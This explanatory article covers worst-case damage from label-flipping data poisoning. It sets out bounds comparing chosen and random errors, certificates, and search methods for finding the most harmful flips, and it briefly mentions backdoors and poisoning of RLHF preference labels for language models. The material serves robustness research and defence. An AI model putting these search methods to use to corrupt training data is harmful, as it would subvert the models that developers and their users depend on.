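# Worst-case analysis of a few wrongly labelled training examples

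## What does it mean to analyse the worst case of a few wrong labels?

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples that each come with an answer, called a label. To build a spam filter, for instance, an email provider collects thousands of messages, asks people to mark each one "spam" or "not spam", and trains a model on the marked messages. Some of the labels will be wrong, usually because people misread messages or click the wrong button, and occasionally because someone wants the filter to fail. Worst-case analysis of label errors studies how much a small, fixed number of wrong labels could harm the trained model if they fell on the examples where they hurt most.

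The examples and their labels together form the training set. Training on it produces a classifier, a program that takes a new input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Most learning algorithms choose a classifier by minimising a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answers differ more from the training labels. They usually add a penalty for complicated classifiers, so that the result also works well on new inputs. The labels are the algorithm's only source of correct answers, so it fits a wrong label in the same way as a right one. A *label flip* changes one training example's label to a wrong one and leaves the example itself, such as the text of an email, unchanged.

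### An example with 100 messages

The nearest-neighbour rule classifies a new message by finding the *k* training messages most similar to it and returning the label that most of them carry. Suppose *k* = 3, the training set has 100 messages, and the new message is not spam. Its three nearest neighbours are all labelled "not spam", so the vote for the correct label is three to nil.

Flipping one label leaves the vote at two to one or better, so the answer does not change. Flipping two labels reverses the answer if both belong to the three neighbours. Someone who chooses which two labels to flip can therefore always reverse the answer. If the two labels are chosen at random, there are 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 equally likely pairs, and only 3 of them lie wholly among the neighbours. The probability of a wrong answer is then 3/4,950, or about 0.06%.

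An engineer could mislabel two random examples in this training set, retest the message, repeat this a few hundred times, and quite probably never see the filter fail. The result would be accurate as an average, but it would not show that two particular wrong labels are enough to cause a failure.

### The formal question

Write the inputs in the training set as $X$, their labels as $y$, and the learning algorithm as $A$. The *budget*, $r$, is the largest number of labels that the analysis assumes to be wrong. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, write $B_r(y)$ for the set of all labellings that differ from $y$ in at most $r$ places. Now train a model on every labelling in that set and measure the harm $H$ that each model does. The *worst-case damage* is the largest value that turns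 up:

$$D_r(y) = \max_{\tilde{y} \in B_r(y)} H\big(A(X, \tilde{y})\big)$$

The budget is a maximum, so every labelling allowed under a budget of five is also allowed under a budget of six, and $D_r$ never decreases as $r$ grows. In the nearest-neighbour example, let $H$ be 1 if the new message gets the wrong answer and 0 otherwise. Then $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$.

The definition assumes that the same data always yield the same model. *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) makes this explicit by fixing a deterministic algorithm, which includes preprocessing and the choice of settings. Neural networks usually start training from random weights, so a prediction can change between two runs on identical labels. Experiments with neural networks therefore have to separate that variation from the effect of the flipped labels.

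The worst case then depends on what $H$ measures. *Indiscriminate harm* is a fall in the model's overall accuracy. In *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, by Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), the attacker changes at most a fixed number of labels to make the classification error as large as possible. *Targeted harm* is a wrong answer on one chosen input or group of inputs, while overall accuracy changes little. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, by Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), gives the example of an attack on speech recognition that changes the system's output when one particular person says one particular digit. *The security of machine learning*, by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), treats the two as ends of a spectrum, since an attacker may care about one message, a family of similar messages or the whole inbox.

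The two kinds of harm can require very different numbers of wrong labels. The two flips in the example affect only messages that have the relabelled examples among their three nearest neighbours. The filter classifies the rest of the inbox as before, so a developer who watches only overall accuracy would probably notice nothing. Targeted harm can take few wrong labels in larger models too. Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set of training labels whose change reverses a given prediction. For two-class models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, they found that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points was always enough.

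### What else can go wrong with training data, and who can do it

Label flips are a special case of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Another kind is *data injection*, in which an attacker adds new corrupted examples and so controls their content and, in many cases, their labels. In the nearest-neighbour example, an attacker could submit two near-copies of the target message, both marked "spam". These would outvote the one genuine neighbour left among the nearest three, even though all 100 original labels were right. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, point out that an outsider usually cannot change an existing training database but can often supply new data to it. Injection is therefore the natural way to model an outsider, and label flips are better suited to modelling the people and pipelines that do the labelling.

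A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model learns from corrupted data and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a spammer might get training messages that contain an odd string of characters labelled "not spam", and later put the same string into real spam. Goldblum and colleagues set backdoors apart because the attacker has to alter both the training data and the input at the time of use. Targeted harm from label flips doesn't require any change to the target message.

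Any figure for worst-case damage depends on a *threat model*, which specifies who or what can corrupt the data, how much of it, with what knowledge and to what effect. The budget is the limit on how much data can be corrupted. The source of the corruption is often an ordinary user. Xiao and colleagues mention collaborative spam filters, where users' reports become training labels and anyone with an account can file false ones. They also mention an online detector of malicious PDF files that prompts the people who submit files to confirm its verdicts.

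Researchers tend to assume the worst about what an attacker knows. In *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) give their attacker the full training data, the learning algorithm and the loss function. They concede that this is unrealistic, but defend it as useful where a system needs some assurance about its performance. Barreno and colleagues also prefer to overestimate an attacker than to underestimate one. The assumption makes the result an upper bound, because an attacker who knows less cannot do more harm with the same number of flips. It is still fair to object that such an analysis exaggerates what a real attacker would achieve.

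Xiao and colleagues also treat every flip as equally difficult, a simplification that gets less attention. A reviewer is more likely to catch an obvious lottery scam marked "not spam" than a mislabelled newsletter that was a borderline case, so some of the labellings in $B_r(y)$ would be hard to get past a careful team.

The field grew out of work on spam filtering. Theorists, notably Michael Kearns and Ming Li in 1993, had already studied maliciously chosen training errors, but the practical demonstrations used SpamBayes, a popular statistical filter. *Exploiting machine learning to subvert your spam filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed that an adversary with access to only 1% of the training messages could make the filter useless. In a later account by Barreno and colleagues, when messages filled with common words from Usenet discussion groups made up 1% of an inbox of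 about 1,000 messages, the share of legitimate mail that the filter classified correctly fell from 97% to 47%. Strictly, this was data injection, because the attack messages were new and their "spam" label was arguably correct, although *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) counts the work as the earliest label-flipping attack. *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2011) then studied an attacker who changes only labels, choosing which existing ones to flip. It attacked the support vector machine, a classifier that places the boundary between two classes to leave the widest possible margin.

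### Why the exact answer is usually out of reach

With 100 messages, two classes and a budget of two, there are 5,051 labellings to try, including the original one. A computer could train a small model on each of them. With 1,000 messages and a budget of ten, which is 1% of the labels, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten. At a million training runs per second, trying them all would take more than eight billion years. With more than two classes there are even more labellings, because each chosen example can take any of several wrong labels.

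For a few models, the structure of the problem makes it possible to find the worst case without trying every combination of labels. The nearest-neighbour rule needs only a count of votes. In linear regression, as Meyer and colleagues show, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights depend only on the inputs. An analyst can therefore find the most damaging changes by ranking them by their weighted effect in the harmful direction, without retraining anything. For most other models, the effect of one flip depends on which other labels have changed. Xiao and colleagues class the search for support vector machines as NP-hard, which means that no known method is sure to find the exact answer in manageable time as the data grow.

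Researchers therefore bound the worst case from below and from above. Lower bounds come from attacks, which in this setting are search procedures for harmful labellings. If a search finds a labelling within the budget, and the model trained on it does harm $h$, then $D_r$ is at least $h$, however crude the search was. For example, Paudice and colleagues trained a linear classifier on 100 images to tell the handwritten digits 1 and 7 apart. When they flipped 20 of the labels, chosen by a step-by-step search, the average error rose sixfold. The worst-case damage at that budget is at least as bad, and some other choice of 20 may well be worse.

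Researchers use certificates to bound the worst case from above. A *certificate* is a proof that no set of at most $r$ label flips changes a given prediction, and the *certified radius* is the largest number of flips for which the proof works. The model's true tolerance may be higher, because many proofs use pessimistic simplifications. Mohgaonkar and colleagues call a certificate exact when its radius equals the true tolerance. They report that an earlier exact method for neural networks was practical only for a few hundred training points. Their own method is faster, but it is best suited to networks of infinite width, which are a mathematical idealisation.

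Suppose a search finds 40 flips that reverse a prediction, and a proof shows that no set of 12 flips can. The largest number of flips that the prediction can always survive is then somewhere from 12 to 39. In the nearest-neighbour example, that number is exactly one, because counting votes proves that the prediction survives any single flip, and the chosen pair of flips reverses it. Failed attacks and proofs are much less informative. An attack that finds nothing may have searched badly, so a developer who reports that a model "withstood" a label-flipping attack has shown only that one search failed. Similarly, a proof that fails may have used too loose a bound.

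Certificates for single predictions also limit indiscriminate harm. If a filter classifies 70 out of 100 test messages correctly, each with a certificate at budget $r$, no set of $r$ label flips can push its accuracy on those 100 messages below 70%. The true minimum may be higher, because a single set of $r$ flips may not make all the other 30 predictions wrong.

### Accidents as well as attackers

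The definition of $D_r$ does not assume an attacker, although researchers write about attackers in this context. The maximum is taken over labellings, and a labelling has the same effect on training whether a saboteur or a tired annotator produced it. The analysis therefore covers what both deliberate and accidental errors could do.

Meyer and colleagues build their framework on this reading. They consider every version of the dataset that might have resulted from correcting its unknown errors, and ask whether a given prediction would be the same for all of them. In one of their examples, a manual check of a small part of a spam dataset suggests that up to 2% of the emails are wrongly labelled. The budget is therefore 2% of the dataset, or 200 labels out of 10,000. If no change of up to 200 labels alters the prediction for a message, the spam filter's operator can rely on that prediction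 with more confidence. If some change does alter it, the changed labelling is a counterexample, and the prediction depends partly on labels that nobody has verified.

This works because the distance between two labellings is the same in both directions. If the recorded labels, now written $y$, differ from the true ones in at most $r$ places, then the true labelling is in $B_r(y)$. A certificate computed from the flawed data therefore also covers the model that would have been trained on the true labels. It guarantees that both models give the message the same label, though that label may be wrong.

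Most accidental errors will do far less damage than the worst case. But the figure of 0.06% in the nearest-neighbour example holds only if errors are spread evenly across the training set, and real annotators' errors are not. The three nearest neighbours of a message resemble it, so they tend to resemble one another. If the message is a shop's newsletter, its neighbours are probably newsletters too, and an annotator who mistakes one of them for spam is likely to mislabel the next one as well, which puts two wrong labels where a saboteur would have put them.

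## How much worse are chosen label errors than random ones?

Chosen label errors can do far more harm than random ones to a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training mistakes. With enough data, random errors in 40% of the labels need not harm the final classifier at all. But someone who chooses which labels to flip can make the learner fail on a whole group of inputs by flipping well under 1% of the labels. Short counting arguments prove both results.

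### Why random errors cancel out

*Random label noise* strikes each label independently, with a fixed probability $\eta$. Take a problem with two classes and a classifier with true error rate $R$, meaning that it gives the wrong answer on a share $R$ of all inputs. It disagrees with a noisy label in two cases. Either the classifier is wrong and the label is right, which has probability $(1-\eta)R$, or the classifier is right and the label is wrong, which has probability $\eta(1-R)$. If both are wrong they agree, because there are only two classes. The expected rate of disagreement is therefore

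$$(1-\eta)R + \eta(1-R) = \eta + (1-2\eta)R$$

As long as $\eta$ is below one half, the factor $1-2\eta$ is positive, so the classifier with the lower true error also has the lower expected disagreement with the noisy labels. Suppose 20% of the labels in a spam dataset are wrong. A filter with a true error of 5% will disagree with about 23% of the labels, and one with a true error of 10% will disagree with about 26%. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, credits this result to Angluin and Laird (1988) and notes that it holds even when none of the available classifiers is perfect.

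Noise does narrow the gap between the two filters, from five percentage points to three, so the learner needs more data to tell them apart. If it chooses among $N$ classifiers, one of them perfect, then

$$m \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

examples are enough for its choice to have a true error below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The noise enters only through $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, which multiplies the required data by about 2.8 when 20% of the labels are wrong, by 25 at 40% and by 100 at 45%.

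The same number of examples is still enough when an adversary has some control over the errors. Sloan proved this for what Diochnos calls malicious classification noise, in which chance picks out each label with probability $\eta$ and an adversary then decides whether to flip each picked label. If every picked label starts out wrong and the adversary restores some of them, each restored label takes one mistake off the perfect classifier's count and at most one off any other classifier's, so the perfect classifier's lead cannot shrink. To do lasting harm, the adversary has to choose which labels can be flipped, instead of leaving that to chance.

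Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning. Noise is part of the process that generates the data. Chance determines which examples an adversary may change, and there is no limit on the total. A poisoning attacker chooses which examples to change, up to a limit fixed in advance. The worst-case damage $D_r$ therefore describes the poisoning attacker.

### What the choice of place is worth

Suppose an attacker flips $r$ of $n$ training labels, a share $\eta = r/n$. One of the classifiers available to the learner is perfect, so after the attack it disagrees with exactly $r$ labels. The learner returns the classifier $h$ with the fewest disagreements, so $h$ disagrees with at most $r$ labels.

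If $h$ gets the true label of a training point wrong, either the attacker flipped that label or $h$ disagrees with a label that nobody touched. There are at most $r$ points of each kind, so $h$ is wrong on at most $2r$ training points, a share of $2\eta$. If the best available classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the points, the same argument gives a limit of $e + 2\eta$.

An attacker can reach this limit if the data contain a group of examples that the learner could get entirely wrong. Imagine 10,000 training messages, including 100 newsletters from one small charity. One available filter is right about every message. Another wrongly marks all the newsletters as spam but is right about everything else. On the original labels, the first filter makes no mistakes and the second makes 100. If an attacker flips the labels of 50 newsletters, each filter makes 50 mistakes, and the learner has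 no basis for preferring the right one. With one more flip, the wrong filter makes 49 mistakes and the right one makes 51. By changing about 0.5% of the labels, the attacker can therefore make the learner wrong about 1% of the messages.

Random noise at the same 0.5% rate would flip an average of half a label among the 100 newsletters. The probability that it flips 50 or more is less than one in $10^{86}$. Even random noise at 20%, which flips about 2,000 labels across the dataset, has about two chances in a hundred billion of flipping at least 50 newsletter labels.

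The developer would have trouble noticing the attack from the training results. When the two filters tie, each disagrees with 0.5% of the labels, although one makes no true errors and the other misclassifies 1% of the messages. They would also tie on a test set with the same corruption.

The counting argument covers only the training points, and a classifier can do worse on new inputs if there are few data or the set of available classifiers is very rich. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, credits Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) with showing that, given enough data, minimising training mistakes keeps the error on new inputs to about $2\eta$, and that no learner that gives a fixed answer to each input can guarantee a lower error. Their proof that no such learner can do better resembles the charity example. The attacker splits the labels of one frequently repeated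 input evenly between two answers, so whichever answer the learner picks may be wrong.

Blanc shows that a learner can guarantee an error of about $\eta$ instead if its classifier may answer at random. A filter that tossed a coin for each of the charity's newsletters would misclassify about half of them, or 0.5% of all messages, which halves the worst-case error rate. The coin toss is needed only when a single input makes up much of the data. Otherwise, Blanc's method can be converted into a classifier with fixed answers and a similar error.

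Diochnos gives an example of label poisoning that he calls catastrophic. Each input is a string of $n$ yes/no features, all strings are equally likely, and the correct answer depends only on how many features are "yes". A learner that minimises mistakes therefore takes a majority vote among the training labels for each count. The attacker picks a set of counts that together cover slightly more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the inputs and flips just over half of the training labels at each count. The learner then misclassifies every input with those counts.

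The attacker needs to flip only slightly more than a fraction $\varepsilon/2$ of the labels. For example, with 6,400 features and a large enough sample, an attacker who can flip 3% of the labels can force an error of at least 5%. "Catastrophic" here means that the learner misses its target of an error below $\varepsilon$, however much data it has, not that the classifier becomes useless. The error in this example is between 5% and 6%, which is close to the $2\eta$ bound of 6% but doesn't exceed it. With random noise at a rate of 40%, the same learner would still meet its 5% target with 95% probability, although the formula above then requires about 89 million examples.

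### When the inputs can change too

The tolerance for errors that fall by chance disappears if the adversary can alter inputs as well as labels. In the *malicious noise* model, chance still determines which examples the adversary may touch, but the adversary can replace each one with any input and label. No learner that gives a fixed answer to each input can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$ if the noise rate is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or higher. This limit is about 4.8% for a target error of 5%, and about 0.99% for a target error of 1%.

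Diochnos proves this by adapting an argument of Kearns and Li's. Suppose that there are two kinds of message, a common kind and a rare kind that makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of the data. Two candidate classifiers agree on the common kind and disagree on the rare kind. Whenever chance gives the adversary an opening, it inserts a message of the rare kind with the wrong label. Honest messages of the rare kind turn up at a rate of $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$ and false ones at a rate of $\eta$. The two rates are equal when

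$$(1-\eta)\varepsilon = \eta, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \eta = \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

The training data then look the same whichever classifier is correct, and collecting more of them doesn't help. An adversary who can only flip labels can't cause this, because it gets access to only a random share $\eta$ of the rare messages, and most of them keep their correct labels. An adversary who also controls the inputs can concentrate false examples in one place, and a poisoning attacker achieves the same effect by choosing where to flip labels.

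The table compares the results that Blanc and Diochnos present. It gives the lowest error that a learner can guarantee whatever the input distribution, given enough data and an original labelling that some available classifier matches perfectly.

| What the adversary controls | Classifier with fixed answers | Classifier that may answer at random |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, in places set by chance ($\eta$ below one half) | close to 0 | close to 0 |
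| Labels only, in places of its choice | $2\eta$ | $\eta$ |
| Inputs and labels, in places set by chance | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ | half of $\eta/(1-\eta)$ |
| Inputs and labels, in places of its choice | $2\eta$ | $1.5\eta$ |

At a corruption rate of 1%, an adversary who chooses which labels to flip can force an error of 2% on a classifier with fixed answers. An adversary who can rewrite whole examples, but only ones picked at random, can force only about 1%. The chosen flips do more damage because each one removes a correct label from the target group and adds a wrong one, whereas a rewritten example adds a wrong label to the group but usually replaces an example from outside it.

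### Why other learners can do worse

So far the learner has minimised the number of mistakes, which is often impractical. Diochnos includes a proof that this is NP-hard even for rules as simple as "answer yes if all the features on this list are present". Practical methods usually minimise a substitute that is easier to compute. For linear classifiers, which divide the inputs with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, the substitute is normally a convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program can find the lowest point by moving steadily downhill.

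A convex loss also depends on how far each example is on the wrong side of the boundary. Support vector machines, for example, use the hinge loss, which is $\max(0, 1 - ys)$ for an input with score $s$ and label $y = \pm 1$. A borderline mistake, with a score close to zero, has a loss of about 1, while a flipped label on a clear-cut example with a score of 10 has a loss of 11. Training may therefore produce several new borderline mistakes to reduce the loss from a single flip. The argument behind the $2\eta$ bound no longer applies, because it required each flip to count once.

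The worst-case damage from chosen label errors is known for some constructed cases. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2020) proves that, for linear classifiers, minimising a convex loss cannot guarantee an error within any fixed multiple of the share of flipped labels, however large that multiple is. This is true even when the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), which is normally an easy case.

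Convex losses can also fail without an attacker. *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2019) considers random errors whose probability varies by input, up to a maximum of $\eta$. It describes small sets of points in the plane for which the minimiser of a convex loss has an error proportional to $\eta/\gamma$, up to a maximum of one half. Here $\gamma$ is the margin, the distance between the best boundary and the nearest point, when all the points lie within a distance of 1 from the centre. With a margin of 0.05, the error is on the order of 20 times the noise rate. The construction builds on work by Long and Servedio, who showed that purely random noise can cause certain methods that combine many weak classifiers by minimising a convex loss to fail. Random noise is therefore harmless for learners that count mistakes and have plenty of data, but its effect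 on other learners depends on the data. These examples were built to make the methods fail, and the errors are probably smaller on ordinary datasets.

### Where natural errors fall

*Natural label errors*, the mistakes of real annotators and pipelines, fit neither model well because they are not chosen to cause harm but are not spread evenly either. Dawson and Polikar (2021) treat them in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models* as the errors of good-faith labellers, which vary with the example and the person. They contrast these errors with the labels of an adversary who submits the wrong answer that is easiest to mistake for the right one.

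A learner that counts mistakes still reaches the correct answer everywhere in the long run if each input's probability of a wrong label is below one half, even when that probability varies between inputs. For example, an annotator who mislabels 30% of newsletters and 2% of everything else makes learning harder but doesn't change the eventual result. Labels assigned by a program can break this condition. Diochnos gives the example of pseudo-labels, which an earlier model assigns to unlabelled data. That model may be wrong more than half the time in some regions, and more data of the same kind would then only reinforce the error. The location of the errors also matters for neural networks. In an illustration by Zhang and colleagues, scattered errors hardly affect learning, while clusters of errors far from the class boundary mislead the network badly.

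The best-known measurements of natural error are in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). They used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used datasets, then showed each flagged example to five crowd workers. For the two largest datasets, they checked only a sample of the flagged examples. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five workers agreed with it.

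| Dataset | Contents | Labels judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 classes | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 classes | 5.85% |
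| QuickDraw | sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which Northcutt and colleagues describe as a lower bound because nobody checked the labels the algorithm passed. The figures come mostly from test sets, so they are only a rough guide to the training data. Some of the errors are not strictly label flips. Of the 2,916 wrong labels in ImageNet, the workers agreed on a single better label for 1,428. In the other cases they thought that both labels applied or that neither did, or they reached no majority. The checks also confirmed that most errors were systematic rather than random. In ImageNet, for example, a tiger is more likely to be mislabelled "cheetah" than "CD player".

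Error rates can be much higher when ordinary annotators do the work. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that Wei and colleagues had relabelled by asking three people about each image and taking the majority answer. About 9% of the new labels were wrong for CIFAR-10 and about 40% for CIFAR-100, compared with roughly 0.5% and 6% of the standard labels in the table above. The error rate evidently depends on the labelling process at least as much as on the images, so a team that hires a crowd to label new data should probably not expect an error rate as low as a polished benchmark's.

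All of these rates except MNIST's are above the 0.5% of labels that the attacker needed in the charity example. If an attacker could choose which 3.3% of the labels were wrong, the $2\eta$ bound would allow an error of 6.6% even for a learner that minimises mistakes perfectly. Natural errors at the same rate usually do much less harm, because they rarely make up half the labels in any sizeable group.

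### Random errors and small changes to the input

Large neural networks often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, and the $2\eta$ bound is then of little use. Such a network gives a truly wrong answer at exactly the training points with wrong labels, so the harm depends on how it classifies inputs between the training points. In many experiments, random label noise hardly reduces its accuracy on new inputs. Paleka and Sanyal studied a different harm, adversarial risk, which is the probability that a small change to an input, of size at most $\rho$, can make the classifier wrong. A network can be accurate on ordinary photographs and still have a high adversarial risk.

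Measured by adversarial risk, choosing where the errors go does surprisingly little more harm than placing them at random. Paleka and Sanyal compare a poisoner, who places a given share of wrongly labelled points wherever they do most harm, with uniform random noise at the same rate. They prove that uniform noise creates at least half as much adversarial risk as the poisoner, provided that the poisoner's risk is substantial. The result also requires that, in the random case, changes to the input may be twice as large and the training set is larger by a factor that grows with the logarithm of its size.

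Each wrong label the network fits makes the inputs around it vulnerable. A poisoner places wrong labels so that these vulnerable neighbourhoods cover as much of the data as possible. With the extra data, random errors are also likely to land in nearly all of the important neighbourhoods. But a larger training set at the same noise rate contains more wrong labels, so the theorem compares equal noise rates, not equal numbers of wrong labels. A poisoner limited to a few flips still does more damage than the same number of random flips.

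The theorem also treats uniform noise as spread evenly over all examples, and human errors are less harmful than uniform noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label on the relabelled CIFAR images, then did the same with the original labels and with uniform noise at the human error rate. They tested each network by searching for small changes to the test images that would cause mistakes. On both collections, the networks trained on human errors were harder to fool than those trained on uniform noise. On CIFAR-10, the networks trained on human errors were almost as robust as those trained on the original labels, even though about 9% of their training labels were wrong.

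The paper's explanation is that people tend to mislabel unusual images. It estimated how atypical each CIFAR-10 image was from how much worse a network did on the image when trained without it, and the mislabelled images were more atypical than average. An unusual image has few similar images around it, so mislabelling it makes few other inputs vulnerable. The experiment covers only two image collections and one kind of harm, and its result is an average over all inputs.

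The same pattern is less reassuring for rare groups. If errors collect among unusual examples, a dataset with an overall error rate of 3% may well contain small groups with half their labels wrong. In the charity example, 50 such errors would add only half a percentage point to the overall error rate.

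## How is the most damaging set of wrong labels found?

To find out how much harm a few wrong labels could do, a developer has to search for the most damaging set within a limit on the number of wrong labels. There are usually too many possible sets to try them all, so researchers use approximations, which differ mainly in how they handle label changes whose effects depend on one another.

### A search with a training run inside it

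The search is an optimisation on two levels. The outer level chooses at most $r$ labels to flip so that the harm is as large as possible. The inner level is ordinary training on the resulting labels. Paudice and colleagues write the problem down for a linear classifier with weights $w$. With small changes of notation, it is

$$\max_{\tilde{y} \in B_r(y)} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \ell\big(\hat{w}(\tilde{y});\, x'_j, y'_j\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \hat{w}(\tilde{y}) = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(w;\, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

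The inner sum runs over the $n$ training examples. The outer sum runs over $m$ validation examples, a separate set with correct labels that stands in for the inputs the model will receive later. Xiao and colleagues instead measure the harm on the training examples with their original labels.

Training minimizes the loss on the given labels, while the outer level works against it by searching for labels that make a well-fitted model give bad answers elsewhere. The search is slow because judging how harmful a labelling is requires training a model on it, or at least estimating the result. Labels also change all at once, from "spam" to "not spam", so the search can't follow a slope the way training does when it adjusts weights by small amounts.

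Searches often measure harm by the loss instead of the number of wrong answers. Flipping one label may move a classifier's boundary slightly without changing any answer. The error count then stays the same, so it doesn't show whether the flip was a useful first step. The loss does change, because it also depends on how far each example lies from the boundary.

### One flip at a time

The simplest approximation is a greedy search. Paudice and colleagues' version tries each possible flip by itself, retrains the classifier each time, and keeps the flip that raises the validation loss most. It then repeats this with the remaining labels until it has made the allowed number of flips. For 100 training examples and 20 flips, this takes 1,810 training runs, compared with about 5.4 × 10²⁰ to try every set of 20 labels. With 10,000 examples and 100 flips, it would take nearly a million runs, which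 is feasible for a small linear model but not for a large neural network.

The paper tests the search on three two-class problems: benign and malignant tumours, the digits 1 and 7, and spam. Each classifier had 100 training examples, and the results are averages over ten random selections of data. Flipping 20 labels multiplied the error by 2.8 for the tumours, 4.5 for spam and 6 for the digits. The paper does not compare these results with flipping 20 labels at random, so it is hard to say how much of the damage came from the choice of labels.

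Such a comparison matters because random flips alone can do a lot of damage, so a large fall in accuracy after a label-flipping attack doesn't prove that the attacker found especially harmful labels. Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, studied models that use a phone's motion sensors to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting. They proposed flipping a random set of labels, training a model, repeating this several times and keeping the worst result. To save time, they made only one draw in their experiments, so their results show the effect of random flips. Flipping 1% of the labels had hardly any effect, but flipping 5% cut a neural network's accuracy from 94% to 77%.

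More random draws help only when harmful sets are fairly common. In the nearest-neighbour example with 100 messages, a thousand random pairs would have about a 45% chance of including one of the three harmful pairs. In the charity example, where the flips have to include 51 newsletters, no practical number of random draws would be enough.

A greedy search does much better than this when each harmful flip makes some difference by itself. But it selects each flip by its immediate effect and never reverses one, so it will probably miss a pair of flips that do almost nothing separately but a lot of damage together.

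### Fractional labels and clusters of flips

Xiao and colleagues compare several ways around this problem for support vector machines. One is relaxation, which replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to flip each label with a number between 0 and 1. A real label can't be partly flipped, but fractional values let the search improve all its choices at once in small steps.

The first relaxed search also replaces the original goal with the easier one of finding labels that a new classifier fits well and the original classifier fits badly. Choosing the flips and training the new classifier then serve the same goal, so the search can alternate between them. It trains the classifier with the flips fixed, then improves the flips with the classifier fixed, until neither changes. Finally, it rounds the result by flipping the labels with the largest values, up to the budget.

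A second version keeps the original goal. It calculates how the trained boundary would shift if each label changed slightly, moves the labels in the most harmful direction and updates the classifier after each step. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) describes a backdoor method that also computes fractional labels, in this case for a neural network, and then rounds them. Rounding is a drawback in all these methods, because the best fractional answer may spread small changes over many more labels than the budget allows.

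Xiao and colleagues' cluster search looks for label flips that are harmful in combination. It starts from a few single flips and grows each into a set by trying random additions and changes. Each time, it measures the error caused by the whole set, and it keeps only the most harmful sets. A flip that is harmless alone can therefore be kept if it makes an existing set more harmful.

The researchers first tried the searches on artificial data, with 200 training points that a curved boundary separates perfectly. A support vector machine able to draw curved boundaries had a test error of 2.5%, which rose to 21.75% after the cluster search flipped 20 labels (10%). This rise of about 19 percentage points is close to the $2\eta$ limit of 20 points for a learner that minimises mistakes, although that limit doesn't strictly apply to support vector machines.

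The next experiment used 500 training examples from each of five real datasets. With 20% of the labels flipped, the searches pushed the error to almost 50%, no better than tossing a coin. Flipping the same number of labels at random barely raised the error to 30%. The cluster search was the strongest overall but needed much more computing time, and on two of the datasets the cheaper searches did about as well. Since 100 wrong labels out of 500 is more than "a few", the experiment is better evidence of the gap between chosen and random errors than of the danger of a handful of mistakes.

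Xiao and colleagues also tested a simple rule, which was to flip the labels of the examples farthest from the boundary, the most clear-cut ones. This worked rather well against linear support vector machines, as expected, because the hinge loss penalises such examples heavily, but it was not very effective against machines with curved boundaries. A curved boundary can bend around a few isolated wrong labels, but well-chosen flips can also make it bend in the wrong places. A developer who tested only with mislabelled clear-cut examples might therefore wrongly conclude that the more flexible model was safer.

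### Choosing new flips at every training step

All these methods need many training runs. *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi, 2025) avoids this by choosing the flips while a single model trains. Most large models learn in many small steps. Each step computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. In the paper's setting, several computers each process part of the batch, and a server averages their gradients. One corrupt participant can flip labels in its own part, up to a limit at each step.

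The flips that do most harm by the end of training depend on everything that happens in between. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi therefore set a goal for one step only, which is to make the corrupted gradient $g(\tilde{y})$ agree as little as possible with the honest gradient $g^H$:

$$\min_{\tilde{y}} \; \big\langle g^H, \, g(\tilde{y}) \big\rangle$$

This product is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in opposite directions. In logistic regression, each label contributes a separate term to the gradient, so the effects of several flips add up. Choosing the flips with the largest effects, up to the limit, therefore gives the exact optimum for that step. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) uses a similar property for preference labels, which record which of two answers from a language model an annotator judged better.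 The best flips at each step may not produce the best attack over the whole of training, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi leave the search for that attack to future work.

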